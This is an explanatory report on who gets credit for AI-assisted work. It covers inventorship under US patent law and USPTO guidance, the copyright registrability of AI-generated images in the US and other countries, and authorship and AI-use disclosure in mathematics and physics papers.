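Conceiving an invention means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The phrase comes from an 1890 treatise, and courts still use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) summarises the main rulings in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). An inventor must have a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out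 without extensive research, and the inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

Carrying out the idea, which lawyers call reduction to practice, does not normally make anyone an inventor. If one engineer works out a new hinge on paper and another makes it in a workshop, only the first has invented it.

Examiners apply the test to each claim, a numbered statement of what the patent protects. Every claim needs at least one human inventor, but an inventor does not have to contribute to every claim.

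### The Pannu factors for joint inventors

When several people work on an invention, the usual test of whether each is an inventor comes from *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases. Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, had designed an artificial eye lens with looped supports so that it would not snag tissue when a surgeon inserted it. In October 1980 he discussed it with William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, who suggested making it from a single piece of plastic. Pannu patented the one-piece lens in his name alone. He later sued another manufacturer, Iolab, for infringement, and Iolab argued that the patent was invalid because it did not name Link as an inventor.

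The Federal Circuit held that a jury could reasonably find Link to be an inventor, and sent the case back to the lower court. It listed three things that a joint inventor must do:

1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution whose quality is "not insignificant" compared with the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

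The first factor includes reduction to practice because, in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, an inventor may have no definite idea of the invention until an experiment succeeds.

Link's suggestion would take up one line of a transcript, but Pannu could have lost the patent for not naming him as an inventor. The test therefore handles short key ideas better than a word count or a sum of small requirements does. But it doesn't divide credit into shares, because a person either is an inventor or isn't, and each joint inventor normally has rights in the whole patent. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) explains that even an inventor not named on the patent can use the invention without paying the others, unless that person has signed the rights away.

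### DABUS and *Thaler v. Vidal*

Stephen Thaler, a technologist, built an AI system called DABUS and applied for patents on two of its products: a light beacon that flashes to attract attention and a drinks container based on fractal geometry. He named DABUS as the only inventor. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), he argued that neither he nor any other person met the criteria for being an inventor.

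The USPTO refused the applications in 2020, and a district court upheld the refusal. In August 2022 the Federal Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that this word means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. (Thaler also brought a copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.)

The judges based their ruling on one word of the statute, so they did not need to decide whether DABUS had come up with the beacon. They also left open whether people can patent what they invent with an AI system's help.

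Other countries have mostly reached the same result. *When AI drives discovery* (Kim, 2026) notes that the European Patent Office also rejected DABUS as an inventor, and *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi) reports that India requires human inventors too. But South Africa granted a patent that lists DABUS as the inventor. Law & Crime reports that this did not sway the American judges, because the South African office had not been interpreting US law.

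### The 2024 guidance: a significant contribution

Few applicants claim, as Thaler did, that no person invented anything. Far more often, a person works with a model and both supply ideas. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024) addressed this case. The agency accepted that an AI system may contribute something that would qualify a person as an inventor. Because an AI system cannot be an inventor, examiners had to ask whether a person had also contributed enough to qualify.

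To answer this, the office borrowed the Pannu factors. Courts had used them to compare people with each other, but the office now applied them even to someone working alone with AI. It added five principles:

- Using AI does not disqualify anyone from being an inventor.
- Giving an AI system a problem may not be enough. Writing a prompt that draws out a particular solution to a specific problem may be.
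- Recognising the value of an output, or making it, is not necessarily enough. Improving it significantly may be, and so may a successful experiment in some cases.
- Designing, building or training an AI system to solve a specific problem may be enough.
- Owning or overseeing an AI system is not enough by itself.

The office wanted patents to reward human ingenuity, and did not want them to lock up innovations that had involved none.

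### The 2025 guidance: AI as a tool

In November 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew all of this guidance. In the new guidance, AI systems are "instruments used by human inventors", comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. They may generate ideas, but they cannot be joint inventors because they are not people. When one person works with AI, the Pannu factors, which test joint inventorship, do not apply, and the examiner asks only whether that person conceived the invention. When two or more people are involved, the factors still apply among them.

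The office supports this with old rulings that allow inventors to take ideas from elsewhere. In an 1853 case about Samuel Morse, for example, the Supreme Court held that seeking advice from the best sources had not made him any less of an inventor.

Rich and Borella (2025) see the change as one of emphasis. They point out that both documents rest on the same court decisions, but that the new administration wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. Law firms read the new text differently from one another. Holland & Knight (2026) still consider a significant human contribution to conception the critical question, while Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and Patentability* treats the Pannu factors as no longer the standard.

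On paper, the 2025 test is easier for a lone inventor in one way, because it no longer compares the person's contribution with the whole invention, including whatever the model supplied. It is also harder than the 2024 test, because the inventor must have conceived the complete idea, where a significant part of it used to be enough.

### One molecule under both rules

Suppose a chemist asks a general-purpose model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The model proposes one that nobody has described before. She recognises that it is promising and makes it, but finds that the body breaks it down too quickly. She then replaces one group of atoms so that it lasts longer. Her patent application has two claims, one for the model's molecule and one for her modified version.

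Under the 2024 guidance, she would probably not be the inventor of the model's molecule. Stating the problem would not be enough on its own to make her an inventor, and neither would recognising the answer or making the molecule. She could argue that her prompt was unusually specific, or that nobody could have known the molecule worked until her experiment succeeded.

The chemist would have a much stronger claim to the modified molecule. In the USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, an example published with the 2024 guidance, a professor, Marisa, has a colleague run about 20,000 known compounds through a model that predicts how strongly each binds to a protein. Marisa and a postdoctoral fellow, Naz, make the best six, find that the top one also binds to the healthy form of the protein, and work out how to change it. They are the inventors of the changed compound,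 but the colleague is not, because he used only the normal skill of his profession. By the same reasoning, the chemist's claim might fail if any competent chemist would have made the same replacement.

The 2025 guidance gives a less certain answer for the model's own molecule. After reading the output, the chemist knew the whole structure, could describe it exactly and needed only ordinary skill to make it. That may meet the test if the model is merely a tool that generates ideas. But conception means forming an idea, and she got this one from the model's output. Courts have held that someone who takes over and appreciates another person's invention has not conceived it, and it would be odd if the same act became conception because the source was a machine. In Mondaq's *Can AI-Discovered Drugs Be Patented?*, lawyers answer "Probably not" to the question of whether telling a model "Make this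 drug" would make a scientist the inventor.

The new rule probably helps her with the modified molecule. She decided which group to replace and had a definite idea of the result, and nobody has to weigh her small change against the model's large contribution. A strict court could still object that she never conceived the rest of the molecule.

The two rules may differ most when people build a model for a specific purpose. In another version of the USPTO's example, Marisa chooses five properties that a good drug should have, and her colleague Raghu builds and trains a model to optimise them. The model then outputs a new compound. Under the 2024 guidance, both are inventors, although neither thought of the compound's structure. Under the 2025 guidance, a lone researcher who had done all this would need to have had the complete idea of the compound, which nobody had until the model produced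 it. The answer is even less clear for two researchers, because the Pannu factors would apply between them and require only a significant contribution from each, but it would still be doubtful whether anyone had conceived the whole invention.

| Claim | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model's molecule, which the chemist recognised and made | Probably no inventor, unless her prompt or experiments count as significant | Uncertain, but probably no inventor |
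| Molecule with the chemist's own change | Chemist, if the change is significant compared with the whole | Probably the chemist |
| Molecule from a model that she built for this problem | Probably the chemist | Uncertain |
| Molecule and change both proposed by the model | No inventor, so she must cancel or amend the claim | Apparently no inventor |

### When the model formed the complete idea

The last row is the hardest case for a patent owner. Kim imagines a company whose AI platform designed a peptide (a short chain of amino acids), identified its use, chose the disease and specified the tests. Researchers followed the platform's instructions and confirmed its predictions. Years later, a generic drug maker attacks the patent, arguing that no human invented the peptide. Kim thinks the patent may lack an inventor.

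She advises companies to have researchers develop such a molecule further, for example by making it last longer in the body or combining it with another drug. The change need not be a breakthrough. It can give the result a human inventor even if the AI's peptide is what makes the result new and non-obvious. If this works, the patent will name only the researchers, and anyone who reads the list of inventors as a record of who had the key ideas will undercredit the AI.

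Courts had not yet ruled on the USPTO's 2025 approach by mid-November 2026, according to *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a summary by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 of an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The year's most relevant decision, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, concerns only human contributors. Fortress sold railings, and two employees of a Chinese quality-control company had suggested changes to the way the railings' cables were tightened. Fortress left both off its patents. After a lawsuit began, it admitted the mistake and found one of them, but nobody could trace the other, who had changed jobs years earlier. US law allows a court to correct the list of inventors only after notifying everyone concerned. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled that the patents could not be corrected without notifying the missing employee and were therefore invalid.

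Lawyers soon applied the ruling to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) considers a patent that names people as inventors of something an AI system conceived entirely. Fortress might have saved its patents by finding the missing man, but in this case there would be no human inventor to find. Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people did invent.

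Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* goes further and argues that if a court accepted an AI system as a true joint inventor, the patent would be invalid even though a person had also contributed. That outcome is less likely because *Thaler* limits inventors to individuals and the USPTO treats AI as a tool, so leaving an AI system off a patent does not omit an inventor.

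### One standard for everyone, and the objections

The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) defends the new rule as longstanding law and applies the same standard to every invention, whether or not anyone used AI. This is practical because examiners do not have to estimate how much a model contributed, which researchers find difficult even with full transcripts. The standard also treats a chemist who gets a hint from a chatbot the same as one who finds it in a journal.

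Comparing AI to a journal or a microscope is weakest when the model supplies the complete solution. Attorneys who agree that AI is a tool can still disagree about whether its user conceived anything. Bloomberg Law's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* accepts that the guidance is straightforward for a single inventor, but objects that it ignores differences between AI models.

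Another objection is that some valuable inventions will be unpatentable because they have no inventor. Companies may then keep them secret, although patents exist partly to encourage publication. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* proposes that Congress let the owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor. That would solve the problem for owners, but patents would record even less about where ideas came from.

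The rule may also reward applicants for not disclosing a model's contribution. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so someone who names herself and omits the model will usually face no questions. A competitor who later challenges the patent needs clear and convincing evidence. IPWatchdog points out that records that don't show who conceived the invention can't prove that the named inventor didn't.

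But staying silent is risky, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its prompts and emails, and in some proceedings the patent owner must prove who invented what. The 2024 guidance relied on the same presumption, so it too depended largely on applicants' honesty. But it told examiners to look for evidence that the named people had not contributed enough, and reminded them that they could ask applicants for more information. The 2025 text has no such instructions.

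Inventors must sign a statement that they believe themselves to be the original inventors. But Zindulka and colleagues found that people who write up a chatbot's idea often remember it as their own, so an inventor could sign a false statement in good faith.

### What to disclose and what to record

Applicants and their lawyers must tell the USPTO what they know that bears on whether an invention is patentable. In 2024 the office said this could include evidence that an AI system made the contribution a named inventor claimed. It did not require applicants to describe their AI use in general, and it expected that they would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship. It also suggested that patent lawyers ask their clients whether and how they used AI. The 2025 guidance does not discuss disclosure, but it left the regulations that impose the duty unchanged.

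Kim warns that a company that knew AI had conceived its peptide, but named people as inventors anyway, could be accused of inequitable conduct, meaning that it deceived the patent office. IPWatchdog considers the danger smaller than it looks, because a challenger must prove specific intent to deceive, and thin records do not prove intent.

Most of the advice from lawyers is about keeping records at the time of the invention. IPWatchdog recommends a dated statement in which the inventor describes the solution and explains what the AI system did and did not contribute. Prompts and outputs are useful background, but a prompt often shows only that someone had a problem. Nixon Peabody makes a similar distinction in its alert. A request to find possible treatments in all available cancer data is too general, so the inventor would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. A request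 to search particular patients' genetic data for genes that meet stated conditions is better evidence that the AI was following a person's idea.

IPWatchdog also advises inventors to keep the options they rejected, with their reasons. In its view, an engineer who can explain why one of forty designs works and the others do not has effectively described the invention. Such a choice adds nothing to the information score of Xie and colleagues, but in a patent dispute it could be the best evidence that a person understood the invention. Companies often lose this evidence because they delete the rejected designs.

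## Copyright: how much of the work a person made

A patent can protect an idea that is definite enough, but copyright protects only expression, meaning the particular words, lines, colours or sounds that convey an idea. Anyone may write a story about a lighthouse keeper from the point of view of the ship he fails to save, as long as they don't copy another writer's version without permission. A person can therefore supply the key idea for a work and hold no copyright in it.

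US courts applied this rule to human collaborators long before anyone used chatbots. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reviews the main cases. In one, a non-profit organisation conceived a sculpture and commissioned an artist to make it. The courts recognised the artist as an author, but held that the organisation's detailed suggestions and directions were not enough to make it one. In another, a man assembled a set of maps and told a printer exactly how to combine them. He was the author of the combined map because the printer had not changed the substance of his work. The cases differ in how much the artist and the printer had left to decide.

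The same reasoning leads to different results for Ruth and Daniel. The Office says that using AI to brainstorm or outline a text should not affect the copyright in what a person then writes. Ruth therefore owns the sentences of her essay, although the chatbot supplied the thesis. Daniel dictated the thesis and every constraint, but he probably owns little of the text that the chatbot wrote. His messages may be copyrighted if they are creative enough, but that copyright does not extend to the chatbot's reply. In both cases, using copyright to decide who had the key ideas would give the wrong answer.

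### Why prompts are usually not enough

The Office published its report in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), says copyright covers AI output only where a person "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

The Office concluded that prompts alone do not meet this test with the technology then generally available. A prompt conveys ideas, and the AI system determines how they are expressed. To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a picture of a cat with glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather. The prompt also contained more than a dozen terms for lighting, focus and finish. Gemini drew the cat, the glasses and the pipe but left out the prompt's "highly detailed wood". It also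 supplied everything the prompt had not mentioned, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

Many users revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times. The U.S. Copyright Office says these revisions don't strengthen a claim to copyright, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright rewards originality, not hard work. The Office also says each new prompt "re-rolls" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them.

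Choosing the best AI-generated picture does not make the user its author. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared it to walking into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one. The visitor had the idea and recognised the right picture, but someone else painted it.

The Office left open the possibility that future systems could give users so much control that the machine's part becomes mechanical, as the printer's was. It also said that systems that rewrite prompts automatically could reduce users' control.

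### What a person can add

A person can own part of an AI-generated work by putting their own expression into it. In 2023 the artist Kris Kashtanova registered *Rose Enigma*, which began as a hand-drawn mask with roses. An AI system turned the drawing into a realistic, three-dimensional picture, but the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems were still visible. The US Copyright Office registered those elements and excluded the realistic lips, lighting and shadows.

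The person's contribution must remain perceptible in the result. Another applicant gave an AI system a photograph and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the resulting picture, *Suryast*, because the picture did not clearly show the applicant's own expression and the applicant had not controlled how the system produced the rest of the image.

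Copyright can also protect a person's creative changes to AI output, or their creative selection and arrangement of it. The information score of Xie and colleagues leaves these contributions out. The Copyright Office generally does not register an arrangement of only two or three elements, and the copyright never covers the AI-generated elements by themselves.

### Three applications compared

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book, also by Kashtanova, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Office registered it, then learned how Kashtanova had made the pictures. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In February 2023 the Office cancelled the registration and replaced it with a narrower one. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”*, the new registration covers the text and the selection and arrangement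 of the text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

In its letter, the Office found that Kashtanova had made creative choices about which pictures to use and where to put them on the page. But it found Midjourney primarily responsible for how the pictures looked, according to Internet and Technology Law's *A New Dawn for Copyright in AI-Generated Works*. One prompt described an elderly woman called Raya, a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship, but the picture showed a woman who was not elderly in a generic science-fiction setting.

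Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art prize at a state fair. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit that followed, describes how he made it. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney generated four pictures. He picked one, asked for variations and picked again. He then fixed flaws in Photoshop and used other software to increase the resolution.

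Allen's application in September 2022 named him as the only author and did not mention AI, but the Office had seen the press coverage. When the examiner asked for the prompts, Allen gave only a general description of them. He argued that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works.

In its final letter, the Office found that Allen's only contribution to Midjourney's picture was the prompt that produced it. Midjourney's training data and the random noise it starts from had mostly determined the expression. But the examiner had told Allen that his later edits added "new creative authorship" and that the Office would consider registering them if he excluded the AI-generated material. Allen declined and asked to register the whole picture. The Office says he could probably have registered his own part, so its refusal was not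 a finding that he had contributed nothing.

Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the image-generation software company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by inpainting an AI-generated picture. Inpainting means marking an area and having the model generate new content only there. He chose among several results for each area. IP Law Group's *A Landmark Ruling* counts about 35 edits, and Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) reports that they took only ten minutes.

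The Office refused the application in August 2024. It reversed its decision after Invoke sent a video of the process, and registered the picture on 30 January 2025. In the letter, the Office found "a sufficient amount of human original authorship" in how Keirsey had selected and arranged the parts. Invoke had not claimed the individual parts because a model had generated them. The case was partly a demonstration for customers, and *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) points out that the registration advertises Invoke's product.

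| Work | What the person did | What the person claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | Wrote the text, prompted for pictures and laid out the pages | The whole book | Text and arrangement registered, pictures excluded |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Entered prompts at least 624 times, chose a picture and edited it | The whole picture | Refused |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Made about 35 local changes and chose among the results | Selection and arrangement only | Registered |

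Allen almost certainly worked harder than Keirsey, but Keirsey could keep most of the picture and decide what to change and where. He claimed only those decisions, so his copyright is narrow. Someone who reused one of the generated parts in a different picture would probably not infringe it.

None of these decisions measures how much of a work a person made. The U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, but it accepts a brief statement and does not ask for proportions. It handles about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it. In Kashtanova's and Allen's cases, it learned about the use of Midjourney only after they had applied, so other registrations may well credit people with expression that a model produced.

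### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*: no human author claimed

Stephen Thaler, who named his system DABUS as an inventor, also tried to register an AI system as an author. In 2019 he applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described it as "Created autonomously by machine", listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and named himself only as the owner.

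The Office refused, a district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025. The appeals court relied on the text of the Copyright Act, which contains provisions that make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons. That ended the case and left Thaler without copyright in the picture.

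The outcome depended on Thaler's application, which said that no person had created the picture. The courts therefore did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Thaler had built the machine, and might have argued that this or some other choice of his had shaped the picture.

### *Allen v. Perlmutter*: is repeated prompting authorship?

Allen's lawsuit does raise that question. He sued the Office in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial, and in January 2026 the Office asked for a ruling in its own favour. Law360's running list of developments in *Allen v. Perlmutter* showed no ruling as of 10 June 2026.

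Even a decision may settle less than artists hope. The judge reviews whether the Office acted reasonably and lawfully on the evidence it had, and does not decide afresh who made the picture. That evidence does not include the prompts, because Allen withheld them. The Office argues that if he wins, the court can only order it to reconsider the application, not to register the picture. If he loses, the ruling will concern a tool from 2022. The Office states in a footnote that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English.

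### China and other countries

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in *Li v. Liu* in November 2023, when it held that Li was the author of a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Li had posted the picture, a realistic image of a young woman, online, and Liu, a blogger, used it without permission. The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image* reports that Liu had to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan, or about $70, in damages.

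Like the American courts, the Beijing court required an author to be human, but it differed from them over what counts as a human contribution. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, Li had selected more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, and the picture reflected his personal expression. Li's prompt count can't be compared directly with Allen's 624, because one request to Stable Diffusion can contain dozens of separate terms.

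The translated judgment in *Li v Liu* (Beijing Internet Court, 2023) records that Li also submitted a video re-creating how he had generated the picture. The court could therefore examine how his choices affected the picture, whereas the American examiner had only Allen's general description of his prompts.

*Li v. Liu* does not bind other Chinese courts, and courts have since put more weight on proof. A court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, refused to protect a designer's Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because she could not produce records of the creative process. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, rejected a claim by a user who had no original records and offered only a simulation made afterwards. A person who did shape a picture can therefore still lose for lack of evidence.

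Japan's 2024 guidelines count some factors that the U.S. Copyright Office disregards. They list the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and any later changes. Allen could have cited something for each factor. South Korea is closer to the United States and protects only the parts that a person has changed or creatively arranged.

British law goes further than any of these. A 1988 statute protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. Thaler's picture might qualify, but when the British government reviewed the provision in 2022, it found no rulings that applied it to AI.

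### Photography, directing and dice

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photograph could have an author even though a camera had recorded the image. The photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed his subject, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Allen argues that he likewise chose the scene, the tone and the composition, and that a person can be the author of a picture without making it by hand.

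The Office accepts that using a machine does not rule out copyright, but replies that Sarony arranged what would appear in the picture, while Allen only described it. Copyright in a photograph also does not cover everything in the frame. In a later case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter, a court held that the copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. So even if prompting is like photography, Allen would own only the features he had determined, not the whole picture he sought to copyright.

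Directing may be a better comparison, because a film director also works by giving instructions. Allen cites an article reporting that Sarony's assistants staged the scene and operated the camera. The Office answers that the Supreme Court did not consider the assistants' work. This addresses the precedent but not the argument, since Sarony could still be the author of a picture that others helped make on his instructions.

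A stronger reply is that a director can correct one detail and keep the rest. The U.S. Copyright Office says that Allen could only accept or reject each picture as a whole, and that nothing suggests his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last. This understates his role somewhat, because he used the earlier results to decide what to write next, and the variations feature let him stay close to a picture he liked. But neither let him move a figure or change a dress while keeping everything else the same.

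The Office's best-known argument is that the same prompt gives unpredictable results. In one of its examples, Midjourney produced twelve different pictures from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All showed a green ceramic jug shaped like an owl, but the exact shape, the shade of green and the eyes varied. Comparing the pictures gives a rough test of who decided what. The features that stay the same can be attributed to the prompt, and those that change to Midjourney. Here, the constant features amount to little more than the idea of such a jug.

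Unpredictability alone is weaker evidence that a person lacked control. The painter Jackson Pollock could not foresee exactly where each drop would land, but he was the author of his paintings because he chose the colours and layers and applied the paint himself. A predictable result does not prove that a person had control, either. Midjourney users can get nearly the same picture each time by fixing the seed, the random number from which the process starts, but they have not decided any more about the picture by doing so. The U.S. Copyright Office says that the degree of human control matters, not whether the outcome is predictable.

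The argument from unpredictability is therefore convincing for short prompts but weaker for long ones. If a prompt specified each figure, its position, its clothes and the source of the light, and the model followed it, the features common to every result could be detailed enough to count as expression. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that someone who gives a model that much detail should be regarded as the author. The Office answered that models do not follow such prompts reliably, but that claim is about the technology of early 2025 and needs retesting as models improve.

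Critics also think the Office draws an arbitrary line between prompting for a whole picture and prompting for part of one. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) accepts that inpainting gives more direct control but argues that any minimally creative selection or arrangement should count, whatever the method. On this view, Allen's choice from roughly 2,500 pictures (624 × 4) should get the same treatment as Keirsey's choices among generated parts.

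The distinction is easier to defend for arrangement than for selection. Keirsey decided how the parts would fit together, while Allen had no parts to arrange. But both chose from a model's outputs, and recognising the one good picture among thousands may itself be a key idea. The Office gives no credit for it because doing so would let people own a picture just because they liked it. Allen concedes a version of this point in his motion, accepting that picking one shell on a beach may not make it one's own.

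Newer models make this distinction harder to apply. A person can ask for a redder dress, then for a lamp further to the left, and get a picture in which nothing else has changed. That person is prompting, as Allen did, but also controlling individual elements, as Keirsey did.

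## Authorship and disclosure in mathematics papers

Mathematicians, not a government office, decide who gets credit for thinking of a proof. They do this by choosing whom to name as authors and what to write about the help they had. They usually list authors alphabetically, so the author line shows who contributed enough to be included but not how much each person did. In 2026 AI models began to supply the main ideas of important proofs, and mathematicians, journals and AI companies adopted conflicting rules for reporting this.

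### Who may be an author

Most publishers follow a rule from the Committee on Publication Ethics, or COPE (2023), which advises journals. Under this rule, AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Human authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for everything it produced. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee has adopted the same statement, according to the society's page *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

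None of COPE's reasons concerns where the ideas came from, so a model could supply every idea in a proof and still not qualify as an author. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025, *Journal of Medical Ethics*) accepts that an AI system cannot take responsibility for a paper but denies that an author has to. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defends COPE's conclusion even for AI agents that carry out research independently, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute.

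The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) goes further and reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. It grew out of a 2025 conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and its website lists 2,616 signatories. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of its authors, told Sloman (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026) that he had never known so much debate over such a short text.

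The declaration argues that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". That labour includes the published mathematics that companies train their models on, which the models often reuse without citation. The declaration therefore asks mathematicians to look for the sources of a model's ideas, and to state in the paper when they cannot find them. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that this risks putting credit for individuals above progress in the field.

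AI companies do not follow the declaration. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) writes that his co-blogger named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI asked the bloggers not to single out the people at the end of the process because, he said, the whole company had made the result possible.

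Fortnow compares this to the ATLAS experiment in particle physics, which signs as a collaboration but lists nearly three thousand people at the end of the paper. He thinks OpenAI should do the same if it publishes the proof in a journal. He would also stop naming the company once it releases the model, because the model would then be a tool. Under that rule, the company's authorship would depend on whether the proof came before or after the model's release, even if the model, prompt and theorem were the same.

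Anthropic soon announced its own disproof of the conjecture, and one of Fortnow's readers pointed out that its author was "Claude", the company's model. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) also notes that OpenAI signs as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude.

When OpenAI released ten later results, it argued in a statement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how the proof came about. The mathematician Michael Harris reprints the statement in *Quick clarification on authorship*. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and write the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The company takes responsibility for their correctness.

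Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, replies that reserving authorship for humans is a political position and need not follow from a universal concept of an author. He adds that OpenAI's practice breaks the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes leading computer science journals. The ACM requires every author to be an identifiable human being and does not permit collective authorship, so neither "Claude" nor "OpenAI" could be listed as an author.

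The ACM also requires every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. If a model generated the whole argument, the paper has no eligible author unless preparing the manuscript counts as a substantial contribution. The model cannot be an author, and the people who can take responsibility for the paper may not have contributed enough. Similarly, a molecule designed entirely by AI may have no inventor. One of Harris's readers suggests letting people list an AI as a co-author and take responsibility for what it contributed.

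Much of the dispute arises because a single author list is used to show both where the ideas came from and who is responsible for the paper. COPE's rule ensures that someone will answer for the paper, but readers who treat the list as a record of who had the ideas will give the model too little credit. Listing Claude as an author gives better information about where the proof came from, although it can credit the model with ideas that came from the literature.

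### A signature on behalf of a model

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), a physics paper from February 2026, tried a compromise by listing four physicists and "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI" as authors. Weil was an executive at the company. The paper concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had often presumed that a certain kind of gluon interaction has zero probability. The paper identifies special conditions under which the probability is not zero and, for one case, gives a simple formula that covers any number of gluons.

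Guevara and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula and that a newer internal OpenAI model proved it. They then checked the result by hand. This account is unusually clear about the conjecture and the proof, but it leaves out some other steps. The general expression already has 32 terms for six gluons. In the special case, the expressions for up to six gluons reduce to a short product, which suggests the formula for any number. They describe this simplification with the words "we find" and don't specify whether a person or a model found it. It may have been as much a key idea as the formula.

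*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), a follow-up from the next month, cites the paper but shortens its fifth author's signature to "K. Weil". Readers who rely on that reference will therefore credit Weil, an executive, with the work of two models.

### How many papers disclose AI use

Hendrik De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) counts how often mathematicians disclose AI use. De Bie looked for a statement about AI in every new paper posted between 14 and 18 September 2026 in two categories of the preprint server that most mathematicians use.

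| Statement | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |

About a third of the papers reported using AI for the mathematics, and De Bie thinks the real figure is probably higher. If the statements are accurate, the real share is between 35 per cent (if none of the 85 papers without a statement used AI in this way) and 91 per cent (if all of them did), as the table shows. Among the 67 papers with a statement, 79 per cent reported mathematical use, but people who used AI may have been more likely to write a statement.

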